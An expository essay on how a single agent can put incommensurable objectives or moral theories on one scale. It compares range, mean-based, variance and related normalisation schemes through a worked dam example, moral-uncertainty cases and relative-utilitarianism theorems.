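# Putting incommensurable objectives on one scale inside a single agent: range, variance and Borda methods, and which of them can be exploited

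## Why objectives without a common unit cannot simply be added

Many decisions serve more than one objective. A government may have to trade income against clean rivers, and a person unsure which moral theory is right has to weigh one theory's recommendations against another's. When the objectives share a unit, such as money, the decision-maker can convert everything to that unit and add. Often they share no unit, and a normalisation scheme is a rule for adding them anyway. It rescales each objective by some property of that objective's own numbers, such as the gap between its best and worst options. The agent then multiplies each rescaled objective by a weight, adds the results to get its compound utility, and picks the option where that is highest.

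Economists met this problem when they tried to add up different people's preferences. Moral philosophers met it when they asked how to act while unsure which moral theory is true, and engineers meet it when they train one system on several reward signals. The same agent, with the same objectives and weights, can choose differently depending on which scheme it uses to combine them. If each objective has a person representing it, some schemes also give that person a reason to exaggerate or to add extra options to the list.

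### What a utility function measures

An objective here is a utility function, which assigns a number to every option, higher for better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains where the numbers come from with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. That ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75.

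Nothing forced the 0 and the 1, though. Call Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, and Bangkok comes out at 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. The new numbers are the old ones times 4, plus 1. Any change of this form, $u' = au + b$ with $a$ positive, is a *positive affine transformation*, and it leaves every preference where it was, including preferences between lotteries. (Celsius and Fahrenheit stand in the same relation.)

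John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such numbers exist. Their theorem puts four conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
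- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.

If an agent's preferences meet all four axioms, the agent acts as if it maximised the expected value of some function $u$, which is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

So a utility function contains less information than its numbers suggest. The traveller's preferences determine that the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, but not how large either step is. Two travellers could make all the same choices, even between lotteries, while the three cities range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. The sum $u_1 + u_2$ therefore has no meaning until somebody chooses a scale, because $u_1 + 10u_2$ represents both sets of preferences equally well and may rank the options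 in the opposite order.

### A dam with two objectives

Suppose a dam operator has two objectives, energy (E) and fish (F), weighted 0.48 and 0.52, and four ways to run the dam.

| Option | Value to E (weight 0.48) | Value to F (weight 0.52) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 55 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 100 |
| D | 45 | 5 |

Each column is in its own unit. Both run from 0 to 100 for convenience, so the shared range doesn't show how a unit of energy compares with a unit of fish. The numbers in each column represent preferences over lotteries. An operator who cared only about energy would be indifferent between B and a lottery with a 55% chance of A and a 45% chance of C. One who cared only about fish would trade B for any lottery between A and C that gave C more than a 10% chance.

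If the operator adds the columns at face value, A scores 48, B 31.6, C 52 and D 24.2, so the operator picks C. If the energy column is then rewritten in units half the size, so that it runs from 0 to 200, A scores 96 and C still scores 52. The operator now picks A, even though nobody's preferences have changed and the official weights are the same.

The algebra shows where the influence went. If the agent rescales each objective before adding, the compound utility is

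$$w_E(a_E u_E + b_E) + w_F(a_F u_F + b_F).$$

The constants $b_E$ and $b_F$ add the same amount to every option, so they drop out of every comparison, but the multipliers remain. The choice depends on the ratio of the *effective* weights, $w_E a_E$ and $w_F a_F$. Doubling the energy column changed these from 0.48 and 0.52 to 0.96 and 0.52, or about 65% and 35%. In this example, A already beats C once E's multiplier exceeds F's by more than a twelfth. Anyone free to choose the multipliers can turn any pair of positive weights into any other. The section heading "Sharing decision utility is sharing power, not welfare," from the LessWrong essay *VNM expected utility theory*, applies here.

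An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no other option is at least as good for every objective and better for at least one. Whatever scale each objective uses, a weighted sum with positive weights always picks a Pareto-optimal option, because any option that was at least as good for every objective and better for one would have a higher sum. Here D is never chosen under any scale, since B gives more energy and more fish. The guarantee holds only if the weights stay fixed while the agent compares options. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on adjusting credences in moral theories to the situation, states a weak form of the principle, which is that if every theory ranks one action below another, the overall ranking must do so too. It then identifies a class of rules that violate even this weak form, in which the context can move the credences to any values.

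Normalisation therefore decides which Pareto-optimal option the agent gets, but a weighted sum can't select all of them. B is Pareto-optimal, yet no positive weights on E and F select it. A lottery with a 55% chance of A and a 45% chance of C scores 55 on E, the same as B, and 45 on F, where B scores only 10. Any weighted sum with positive weights therefore ranks the lottery above B, and at least one of A and C ranks at least as high as the lottery. An agent that chooses B is therefore not maximising a sum of rescaled utilities.

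### Three things called incommensurability

Energy and fish can naturally be called incommensurable, but philosophers have used the word for what Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls "a jumble of loosely related ideas", and rescaling helps with only some of them.

The oldest meaning of "incommensurable" is lacking a shared unit. Greek mathematicians found that no common unit measures both the side and the diagonal of a square. The diagonal is still longer than the side, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) concludes that things without a common unit may still be comparable. The dam operator's objectives are incommensurable in this sense, which is the one normalisation schemes address.

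In a more radical sense, which the current version of *Incommensurable Values* adopts, two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good either. Joseph Raz's example is a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to beat the musical one, and to many people it doesn't seem to. A compound utility can't represent this because it gives each option a single number, so any two options are either ranked or tied, and the smallest improvement breaks a tie. If the effective weights in the dam example are equal, A ties with C at 50, and one more unit of energy makes A win. A scheme will still give the operator an answer when two options are incommensurable in this sense, but only by treating them as ranked or tied.

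How bad that is depends on what the gap consists of. John Broome holds that the apparent cases are vagueness in the word "better", like the vagueness in "bald". On that view, a scale could be one acceptable way of making the word precise. Chang thinks the options may be "on a par", a fourth relation distinct from better, worse and equal, and a scale would misdescribe that relation. If the gap lies inside a single objective, so that energy alone doesn't settle whether one option beats another, completeness fails and there is no utility function to rescale.

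Under strict priority, which James Griffin called "trumping", any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of the other. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) builds this into an AI planner. Designers assign each moral theory to a level, and the planner puts what matters to theories on higher levels ahead of everything on lower ones. In the paper's running example, the best policy under a utilitarian theory involves stealing insulin, the best under an absolutist theory involves waiting, and no policy is best under both. Levels resolve that conflict if someone decides which theory comes first, but if both theories are on the same level, the planner needs another method.

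Making one multiplier enormous can imitate strict priority over a short list of outcomes that are certain, but it fails once there are lotteries. Suppose energy has strict priority over fish, and its effective weight is a million times larger. Accepting a one-in-ten-million chance of losing the whole energy output in return for the full gain in fish still raises the expected total, although strict priority forbids it. A bigger multiplier only lowers the probability at which this happens. Strict priority violates the continuity condition, and it is debatable whether that counts against continuity or against strict priority. Many people feel that no chance of winning $10 could justify a risk to their life, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

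### The same problem under moral uncertainty

Much of the work on normalisation schemes comes from philosophers who ask what a person should do when she doesn't know which moral theory is true. The leading proposal is to maximise *expected choice-worthiness*. An option's choice-worthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is right. The agent multiplies each theory's figure by her credence (degree of belief) in that theory, then adds the results. This is the same calculation as in the dam example, with theories in place of objectives and credences in place of weights, and it has the same problem. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) explain in *Moral Uncertainty* that a theory satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions yields a choice-worthiness function that is unique only up to a positive affine transformation. The theories alone therefore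 don't determine how a difference in choice-worthiness on one compares with a difference on another. This is called the problem of intertheoretic comparisons.

The standard case compares average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, with total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord ask which theory has more at stake when an act halves average wellbeing and quadruples the population. The act doubles total wellbeing, so total utilitarianism requires it and average utilitarianism forbids it.

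We can match the theories' scales in a situation where they agree, but the choice of situation then determines which theory prevails, as the choice of scale did with the dam. In a world with one inhabitant, the average is the total, so suppose both theories assign the same value to that person's wellbeing. In a world of 8 billion people, each with wellbeing $w$, the act raises the total by 8 billion times $w$ and lowers the average by half of $w$. The stakes are therefore 16 billion times as large for total utilitarianism, and an agent 99.9% sure of average utilitarianism would still do what total utilitarianism recommends. Matching the scales on worlds of $10^{100}$ people represents both theories just as correctly, but it makes the stakes for total utilitarianism negligible, so the average view prevails in nearly every real decision.

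Agreement between theories can fail as an anchor in a worse way, by giving inconsistent answers. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. Both theories hold that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, which seems to give them a common unit. But suppose a drug gives each patient nine more years of life, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. Saving one more patient aged 16 is then worth 9 to the utilitarian and $\sqrt{25}-\sqrt{16}=1$ to the prioritarian, while saving one more aged 64 is worth 9 and about 0.54. The exchange rate is 9 to 1 at age 16 and about 17 to 1 at age 64.

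At least some moral theories can be compared, since a human life surely has the same value on two versions of utilitarianism that differ only in whether animals count. Philosophers who conclude that such comparisons are never possible, or almost never, as Broome does, therefore go too far. Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic value comparison*, argues more generally that within some classes of theories, shared principles are strong enough to support exact comparisons, whatever one thinks about comparing Kantianism with utilitarianism. Jennifer Carr tries to avoid the problem by spreading credence over normative hypotheses too small to count as theories. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, replies that the need to justify comparisons isn't specific to theories and applies to these hypotheses too. That seems right, since the dam's operator has no moral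 theories to compare and still lacks a scale.

### What a scheme is for

A scheme for comparing theories might have any of three aims. It might claim to describe how the theories really compare, or to say how an agent ought to treat them whatever the true comparison is, or it might just set up a workable common scale where no true comparison exists. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues draw these distinctions without committing themselves to any of the three. An objection that defeats a scheme under one aim may not apply at all under another.

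The schemes do badly as claims about how theories really compare. MacAskill and colleagues apply them to the two utilitarianisms, with three worlds to rank. One is empty, one has 100 humans, and one has 100 humans and 800 animals, each animal worth half a human. If only humans count, the worlds are worth 0, 100 and 100. If animals count too, they are worth 0, 100 and 500. A scheme that makes the gap between best and worst the same for both theories has to shrink the second list to 0, 20 and 100. This implies that someone who comes to care about animals must value humans at a fifth of what they did before. Equalising some other statistic wouldn't help, because a scheme based only on the pattern of the numbers can't take into account that both theories value humans in the same way.

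The second aim survives this, because someone can hold it while accepting that the true comparison may be different. Its appeal is clearest with extreme theories. Imagine someone 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism, who gives the remaining one in a million to a view on which a lie is wrong unless it does as much good as saving $10^{100}$ lives. If both views put the same value on a life, a lie is, in expectation, as bad as losing $10^{94}$ lives, and she may not lie even to save billions. She might accept that comparison as accurate and still refuse to act on it, on the ground that equally credible theories should have equal influence on her decisions. The obvious objection is that fairness is owed to people, not theories, and that if a decision is minor according to a theory, the agent should record it as minor.

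That retort fails under the third aim, where there is no fact about whose stakes are higher. The agent can't get the stakes wrong, but it still has to choose. MacAskill and colleagues defend normalisation as a method for theories that really are incomparable. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that it could also be used for incommensurable goods, such as the wellbeing and the environmental damage that a development programme brings. The dam operator is in this position. If there were a true rate of exchange between energy and fish, the operator should find it and use it. Without one, the operator can equalise the gap between each objective's best and worst option (range normalisation), equalise the variance of each objective's values (variance normalisation), or keep only the rankings and score each option by how many others it beats (the Borda rule). With the weights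 at 0.48 and 0.52, these three methods lead to three different choices from the table above.

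## Range normalisation and other schemes fixed by the best and worst options

Range normalisation sets every objective's worst option to 0 and its best option to 1. If $\min u$ and $\max u$ are the lowest and highest values an objective $u$ takes over the options, an option $x$ gets the rescaled value

$$\frac{u(x)-\min u}{\max u-\min u}.$$

For the dam this just means dividing both columns by 100. C then has a compound utility of 0.52, against 0.48 for A, about 0.32 for B and 0.24 for D, so the operator picks C. Switching energy to units half the size no longer helps A, because the formula then divides by 200 instead of 100. The scheme also caps each objective's influence. Two options never differ by more than 1 on a rescaled objective, so energy, with a weight of 0.48, can't move any comparison by more than 0.48. (If an objective values every option equally, the formula divides by zero,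 but any constant will do there, since the objective favours nothing.)

### Arguments for equal ranges

Ted Lockhart proposed this rule for moral uncertainty in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), and called it the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In each situation, the agent treats every theory's best available action as equally right, and does the same with every theory's worst. Sepielli (2006) objects in a review of the book that the rule treats the stakes as equal for every theory even when they differ.

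An example in Peitler and Schlag's *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024) shows how large the effect can be. A monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35. If the law imposes a single price of $30, the students' surplus (what they are willing to pay minus what they do pay) falls from $10,000 to $2,500, while the adults' rises from $61,250 to $80,000. The single price therefore raises total surplus by $11,250. Range normalisation instead divides each group's surplus by its maximum, reached at a price of zero, which is $40,000 for students and $245,000 for adults. Students drop from 0.25 to about 0.06 and adults rise from 0.25 to about 0.33, so separate prices score higher if the groups are the same size. Peitler and Schlag consider this an advantage of the method, because nobody compensates the students. Someone who thinks a dollar matters equally to everyone will think the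 method discards useful information. That objection doesn't apply to the dam operator, whose objectives have no common unit like the dollar.

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, reaches a similar rule without appealing to fairness. He starts from the view that a person's welfare consists in how far the world satisfies their preferences, so a utility number only marks a position in that person's ranking. If Ira and Jill are each at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any satisfaction to compare, and Jill could be worse off than Ira only if utility measured something besides satisfaction. The same reasoning applies at the top. If both utility functions are bounded, the two ends fix every position in between, and the only correct comparison sets the bottom to 0 and the top to 1 for both people.

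Hausman doesn't recommend the result. Under this rule, people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off, because the same life sits lower on a scale with a higher top. He concludes that welfare can't be preference satisfaction. Weintraub, in a critical note with the same title as Hausman's paper, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that his case for the rule fails. She adds that if unacceptable comparisons could refute a theory of welfare, they would undermine other plausible theories too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that other schemes for comparing utilities plainly exist. That seems too quick, because Hausman can grant that other formulas exist and still deny that they measure how far the world satisfies someone's preferences.

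Even if Hausman is right, his scale gives the dam operator little help. It covers everything a person has conceived of, and he distinguishes it from one that runs between the best and worst feasible options. The operator would have to place A and C on a scale from the worst imaginable river to the best.

### Relative utilitarianism

When the utilities belong to individuals rather than objectives, economists call the sum of range-normalised utilities *relative utilitarianism*. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if the preferences of individuals and of society all meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions. The theorem does not determine the weights. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) determine them by weakening the conditions that, by Kenneth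 Arrow's impossibility theorem, no rule for combining preferences can meet all at once.

Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives more than any other condition. Under this condition, society's ranking of two options may depend only on how individuals rank those two. Peitler and Schlag show why that is too strict with an example due to Pearce. Four children in a kindergarten get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y. A fifth child has a fatal illness and will die under x but be cured under y. Four of the five prefer x, and how little the extra toy matters to them can't be seen from their rankings of x and y alone. It becomes clear only when x and y are compared with further options, such as one in which another of the children dies. Dhillon and Mertens therefore drop the demand that society ignore the intensity of preferences.

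Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, lists their axioms. In outline, they are:

- Individualism: if every individual is indifferent between all options, so is society.
- Non-triviality: society isn't always indifferent between all options.
- No ill will: society doesn't systematically go against an individual's preferences.
- Monotonicity: society's preferences respond positively, in a weak sense, to a change in one individual's.
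- Independence of redundant alternatives: society's ranking of the other options doesn't depend on how individuals value a redundant one. An option is redundant if some lottery over the others is exactly as good for everyone.
- Continuity: small changes in individuals' preferences produce only small changes in society's.
- Anonymity: if individuals swap preferences, society's ranking stays the same.

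The redundancy axiom is the least familiar of these. In the dam example, B is redundant because a lottery with a 23.5% chance of A, 6.5% of C and 70% of D has the same expected scores, 55 on energy and 10 on fish. Suppose the operator learns that B is really worth 5 on energy and 92 on fish. B is still redundant (the matching lottery is 2.3% A, 91.7% C and 6% D), so under the axiom, the comparison between A, C and D must stay the same. Range normalisation satisfies the axiom because the best and worst values haven't changed. A scheme that uses the average over the four listed options has to change its multipliers because both averages have changed.

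Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, use simpler axioms and steps that are easier to follow. Besides respect for unanimity, they require that the rate at which society trades one person's chance of their best outcome against another's depend only on those two people's preferences. Each person's weight can then depend only on their own preferences, so society can't give people extra weight for having unusual tastes. A version of the redundancy axiom makes each weight constant, so society can't give someone less weight for having bad taste. Anonymity then makes the weights equal.

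Continuity needs a more careful definition than the one-line statement gives. Suppose one person values three options at 1, $0.5+\varepsilon$ and 0, and another values them at 0, $0.5-0.5\varepsilon$ and 1. The sums are 1, $1+0.5\varepsilon$ and 1, so the middle option is best for every positive $\varepsilon$, but at $\varepsilon=0$ society is indifferent between all three. Börgers and Choo point out that Dhillon and Mertens need an intricate definition of continuity to allow for jumps like this.

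These results only partly carry over to one agent with two objectives. The objectives can have unequal weights, since Brandl shows that dropping anonymity leaves a sum of range-normalised utilities with a fixed weight for each individual. The small number of objectives and options is more of a problem. Brandl's proof and Börgers and Choo's both need at least three individuals. Peitler and Schlag's axioms work for two, but only with at least eight possible options, and they prove that with two individuals and four options, other rules also meet their axioms. The theorems therefore support range normalisation as a general policy over many possible options and preferences, but they don't single it out for a table as small as the dam's.

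The individuals in these theorems can also be one person's successive selves. Peitler and Schlag apply the method to such selves, each with its own view of how to spread consumption over a lifetime. In an example with two periods, no discounting, and value proportional to consumption, the first self's utility is $c_1+c_2$. If the second self doesn't care about past consumption, its utility is $c_2$. Each utility can reach at most 1 from a budget of 1, so the compound utility is $c_1+2c_2$, and later consumption counts double. The recommendation to favour the later period depends on people being indifferent to their past consumption, and Peitler and Schlag leave open whether they are.

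### Measuring from the average option

Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objects to Lockhart, among other things, that equalising the distance from worst to best is arbitrary. One could instead equalise the mean and the maximum, which gives *max-mean* normalisation. Amartya Sen had made a similar point in 1970, noting that one could just as well set the worst option to 0 and make the values of all the options add up to 1. With the worst of $n$ options at 0, the total is $n$ times the gap between the mean and the worst, so Sen's alternative is *mean-min* normalisation whenever every objective covers the same number of options. Both offered their schemes as counterexamples, to show that range normalisation has rivals.

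If every option counts equally, the dam's energy values average 50 and its fish values average 28.75. The table shows the gap each scheme divides by and the resulting compound utilities, measured from each objective's worst option.

| Scheme | Gap for E | Gap for F | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.32 | **0.52** | 0.24 |
| Max-mean | 50 | 71.25 | **0.96** | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
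| Mean-min | 50 | 28.75 | 0.96 | 0.71 | **1.81** | 0.52 |

Max-mean switches the choice to A, and mean-min makes C win easily. Both happen because the fish column has one excellent option and three poor ones. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such an objective *bottom-heavy*, because most of its options lie near the bottom of its range. A *top-heavy* objective has most of its options near the top and a few terrible ones.

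Suppose there are ten options. A top-heavy objective values nine of them at 100 and one at 0, and a bottom-heavy objective values one at 100 and nine at 0. Their means are 90 and 10. Max-mean divides the top-heavy values by 10 and the bottom-heavy values by 90, so with equal official weights, the top-heavy objective has nine times the influence. Mean-min reverses the ratio, and range normalisation treats the two alike. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both max-mean and mean-min because they see no case for treating a rare disaster differently from a rare triumph.

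### Paying for control

In the essay *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Stuart Armstrong interprets all three schemes as prices, without arguing for any one of them. The prices are what an imaginary advocate who cares about only one objective would pay to change who controls the decision, where paying means accepting something bad for that objective elsewhere. Range normalisation divides by the most the advocate would pay to take control from a nemesis, who would pick the objective's worst option. Max-mean divides by the price of taking control from a policy that picks at random, and mean-min by the price of replacing the nemesis with the random policy. The max-mean and mean-min prices add up to the range price. For fish, replacing the nemesis with the random policy is worth 28.75 and going from there to full control is worth 71.25, for a total of 100.

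Armstrong also notes that the max-mean price is what an agent that knew nothing about its own utility function would pay to discover it. Before learning it, the agent can only choose at random, and afterwards it can pick the best option, so a random policy seems a more natural starting point than a nemesis. In the dam example, however, each objective is the other's nemesis. Option A is best for energy and worst for fish, while option C is best for fish and worst for energy, so each objective gets its worst option if the other alone determines the choice.

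This gives the max-mean gap a meaning, but it doesn't explain why a top-heavy objective should have nine times the influence of its mirror image. A commenter on Armstrong's essay comes closer by pointing out that an agent with ten objectives can rule out the tenth of the options that each one rates as terrible, but can't choose the one option that each rates as wonderful. A top-heavy objective mostly identifies options to avoid, while a bottom-heavy one mostly identifies a single option to choose. That is a reason to treat disasters and triumphs differently, at least when there are plenty of options to spare, and it favours max-mean over mean-min.

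The prices don't supply a common unit, because each advocate pays in their own objective's utility. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, avoid this problem by measuring payment in probability. Energy's preference for B over D has a strength of 0.55 minus 0.45, or a 10-percentage-point better chance of A instead of C. Probabilities have no unit, so one can compare these strengths across objectives. But this makes the step from certainty of the worst option to certainty of the best worth exactly 1 to everybody. Karni and Weymark treat equal strengths as equal gains as a normative assumption, and accept that this means treating people as if they had equal capacities for wellbeing even if they don't. Armstrong also mentions in a footnote that an advocate who knows how the agent will use any of these prices has a reason to lie about it.

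### Options between the extremes

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object to range normalisation mainly because of how it scales two other kinds of objective, bipolar and outlier. A *bipolar* objective puts almost every option at one of two levels, as does a moral theory on which violating rights is impermissible, everything else is permissible, and further differences hardly matter. An *outlier* objective puts most options close together, with a few extremely good and a few extremely bad exceptions. If both objectives have the same range, the ordinary options differ greatly on the bipolar objective and barely at all on the outlier objective.

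Their example is Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose value is bounded between that of ten billion lives of agony and that of ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and Sophie can save her family of five by lying. If a happy life counts as 1 and a life of agony as −1, the utilitarian range is 20 billion. After rescaling, the lie gains $5/(20\text{ billion})$, or $2.5\times10^{-10}$, on the utilitarian theory and loses 1 on the absolutist one. The loss is still far larger after multiplying by the credences, so Sophie must not lie. At 1% credence in absolutism, she could lie only to save more than about 200 million people. Even at a credence of one in a hundred million, she couldn't lie to save her family.

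Lockhart's own version of the rule gives the opposite answer. It rescales within each decision, and at the door there are only two options, to lie or not. Each theory's scores span the full range across those two options, so utilitarianism wins by 0.99 to 0.01. The example counts against using one scale for everything Sophie might ever face.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this shows that such a scale is unfair, because it denies equally credible theories an "equal say". Whether it does depends on how one measures influence. If influence is the largest difference a theory can make to a comparison, Sophie's scale is fair. In a choice between ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, utilitarianism would have 99 times as much at stake as absolutism could ever have. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues themselves show that range normalisation gives equal say on one way of measuring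 distance between utility functions. If influence means determining the decisions that actually come up, utilitarianism has almost none. The second meaning seems closer to what people want from equal say, but using it requires a view about which options are likely, and range normalisation takes no account of how likely options are.

The example establishes more firmly that the scale depends only on the two extremes, which is troubling even without a theory of fairness. If Sophie learns that the utilitarian limits are really twenty billion lives in each direction, she must save about 400 million people before she may lie, even though no option she will ever face has changed in value relative to any other. It is hard to believe that what she owes her family depends on those limits.

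### Objectives with no best or worst option

Some objectives are unbounded. On total utilitarianism, adding another happy person always makes the world better, so there is no best conceivable world, and the formula for range normalisation has no finite number to divide by. Hausman's argument does not work for unbounded objectives either, because the distance to the top of the scale is infinite for everyone. Sepielli finds serious flaws in a version of Lockhart's principle that compares theories over all conceivable situations. One obvious difficulty with this version is that many theories have no best or worst conceivable option.

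Range normalisation can still work when an objective has no best option. If an objective gives the values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on to an endless series of options, none of them is best, but the values approach 1 and never pass it. Brandl's definition covers such cases by using the limits that the values approach instead of a maximum and minimum.

For an unbounded objective, the agent could cut off the list of options somewhere, but its choice would then depend on the cutoff. Suppose the $k$-th option is worth $k$ to one objective and $-k^2$ to another. Over the first 100 options, the ranges are 99 and 9,999, so the first objective's multiplier is 101 times the second's. Over the first 1,000 options, it is 1,001 times the second's, and the ratio keeps growing as more options are included. Dhillon and Mertens want the set of options to include each person's best and worst alternative, "limited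 only by feasibility and justice". That gives the scale two ends, but somebody has to decide what is feasible and just before the scale can be computed.

Max-mean can still scale an objective that has a best option but no worst one, and mean-min can handle the reverse, provided the objective's average is finite. With infinitely many options, whether the average is finite depends on how much probability the agent gives to the extreme ones.

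## Variance normalisation and its close relatives

Range normalisation sets an objective's scale using only its highest- and lowest-scoring options. One fix is to divide instead by a measure of spread that depends on every option. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* introduces three schemes that do this.

*Variance normalisation* gives every objective the same variance. If an objective $u$ covers $n$ options and has a mean value of $m$, its variance is

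$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_x\,(u(x)-m)^2,$$

and the scheme divides $u$ by the standard deviation $\sigma$. (Subtracting the mean first turns the values into what statisticians call z-scores, but that makes no difference to any comparison between options.) *Mean absolute difference* normalisation, or MD, divides by the average gap between two options. *Mean absolute deviation around the median*, or MADAM, divides by the average distance of the options from the median one.

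For the dam, with every option counting equally, the three schemes give these results, again measured from each objective's worst option:

| Scheme | Spread of E | Spread of F | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 35.5 | 41.3 | **1.35** | 0.87 | 1.26 | 0.67 |
| MD | 51.7 | 50.8 | 0.93 | 0.61 | **1.02** | 0.47 |
| MADAM | 27.5 | 26.3 | 1.75 | 1.16 | **1.98** | 0.88 |

So the operator picks A under variance normalisation and C under the other two. A still beats C only if energy's multiplier exceeds that of fish by more than a twelfth, which happens only under variance normalisation. Variance squares each option's distance from the average, so C, at 71.25 above the average for fish, supplies about three quarters of the fish column's variance. MD and MADAM don't square anything, so a single outstanding option raises them less.

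The three schemes agree on the cases that caused problems for rival methods. Reversing an objective's preferences leaves all three spreads unchanged, so top-heavy and bottom-heavy objectives are treated equally. All three also give a bipolar objective less influence relative to an outlier objective than range normalisation does. Suppose a bipolar objective puts five options at 0 and five at 100, while an outlier objective puts one at 0, eight at 50 and one at 100. Under variance, a given difference on the outlier objective counts 2.2 times as much as the same difference on the bipolar one, compared with 2.8 times under MD and five times under MADAM. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they have no clear intuition about which of these figures is right, so they look for an argument that would single out one scheme.

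### Equal say

Their arguments start from the *principle of equal say*, which holds that if an agent gives two theories equal credence, the theories should in some sense have equal influence over what the agent does. The motive is neutrality. If the agent is nearly certain of a theory, whichever theory it is, that theory shouldn't generally lose out to an extreme rival with a tiny credence. For objectives with unequal weights, the principle requires that influence depend only on the weights and not on an objective's pattern of values.

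This doesn't guarantee a fair outcome in any particular decision. With variance normalisation, the agent runs the dam entirely for energy, even though fish has the larger official weight. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make "in some sense" precise in two ways, one geometric and one from the study of elections. MacAskill and colleagues credit the proofs to an unpublished manuscript by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) dates to 2013.

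### Say as distance from indifference

A flat objective, one that values every option equally, never affects the choice. If we multiply any other objective by 0.1, then by 0.01 and so on, it gets closer to being flat and its influence fades. This suggests measuring an objective's influence by how far its rescaled values lie from the nearest flat ones. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare making this distance equal for every theory to giving each the same amount of credit to spend on moving away from indifference.

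We can turn this into a number by treating each objective as a point with one coordinate per option. With two options, the point lies in a plane, and the flat objectives form the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal. An objective with values 3 and 4 is about 0.7 from that line, and one with values −4 and 1 is about 3.5 away. To give both objectives equal influence, we rescale them until these distances match.

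The calculation works the same way with more options:

1. Subtract the mean $m$ from every value. This moves the point parallel to the line of flat objectives, so its distance from the line stays the same.
2. The new values add up to zero, which means that the point now lies in the direction perpendicular to the line. The nearest flat objective is therefore the one that gives every option 0.
3. By Pythagoras, the distance is $\sqrt{\sum_x (u(x)-m)^2}$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times the standard deviation.

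Cotton-Barratt and colleagues state that an objective's distance from indifference equals its standard deviation, omitting the factor $\sqrt{n}$. The error is harmless because all the objectives in a decision cover the same options and so have the same factor, which means that objectives at equal distances have equal variances. With four options, energy lies 71.1 from indifference and fish 82.6, twice the standard deviations in the table.

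That conclusion depends on using Euclidean distance. We could instead add up the absolute differences between an objective's values and the flat value, or take only the largest difference. Each measure has its own nearest flat objective and leads to a different normalisation scheme.

| Measure of distance | Nearest flat value | Distance for E | Distance for F | Scheme | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
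| Sum of absolute differences | Median | 110 | 105 | MADAM | C |
| Euclidean | Mean | 71.1 | 82.6 | Variance | A |
| Largest difference | Midpoint of the range | 50 | 50 | Range | C |

The sum of absolute differences ($p=1$), Euclidean distance ($p=2$) and the largest difference (the limit as $p$ grows) belong to an infinite family, in which the distance to a flat value $a$ is $\left(\sum_x |u(x)-a|^p\right)^{1/p}$. In the dam example, A wins for $p$ from about 1.3 to about 4, and C wins for all other values.

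### Is Euclidean distance a matter of taste?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that Euclidean distance isn't obviously correct and that "mathematical taste" might lead people to different members of the family. They claim only that the argument narrows the set of candidates. It rules out max-mean and mean-min, because any ordinary measure of length gives an objective and its exact reverse the same length, and those two schemes don't.

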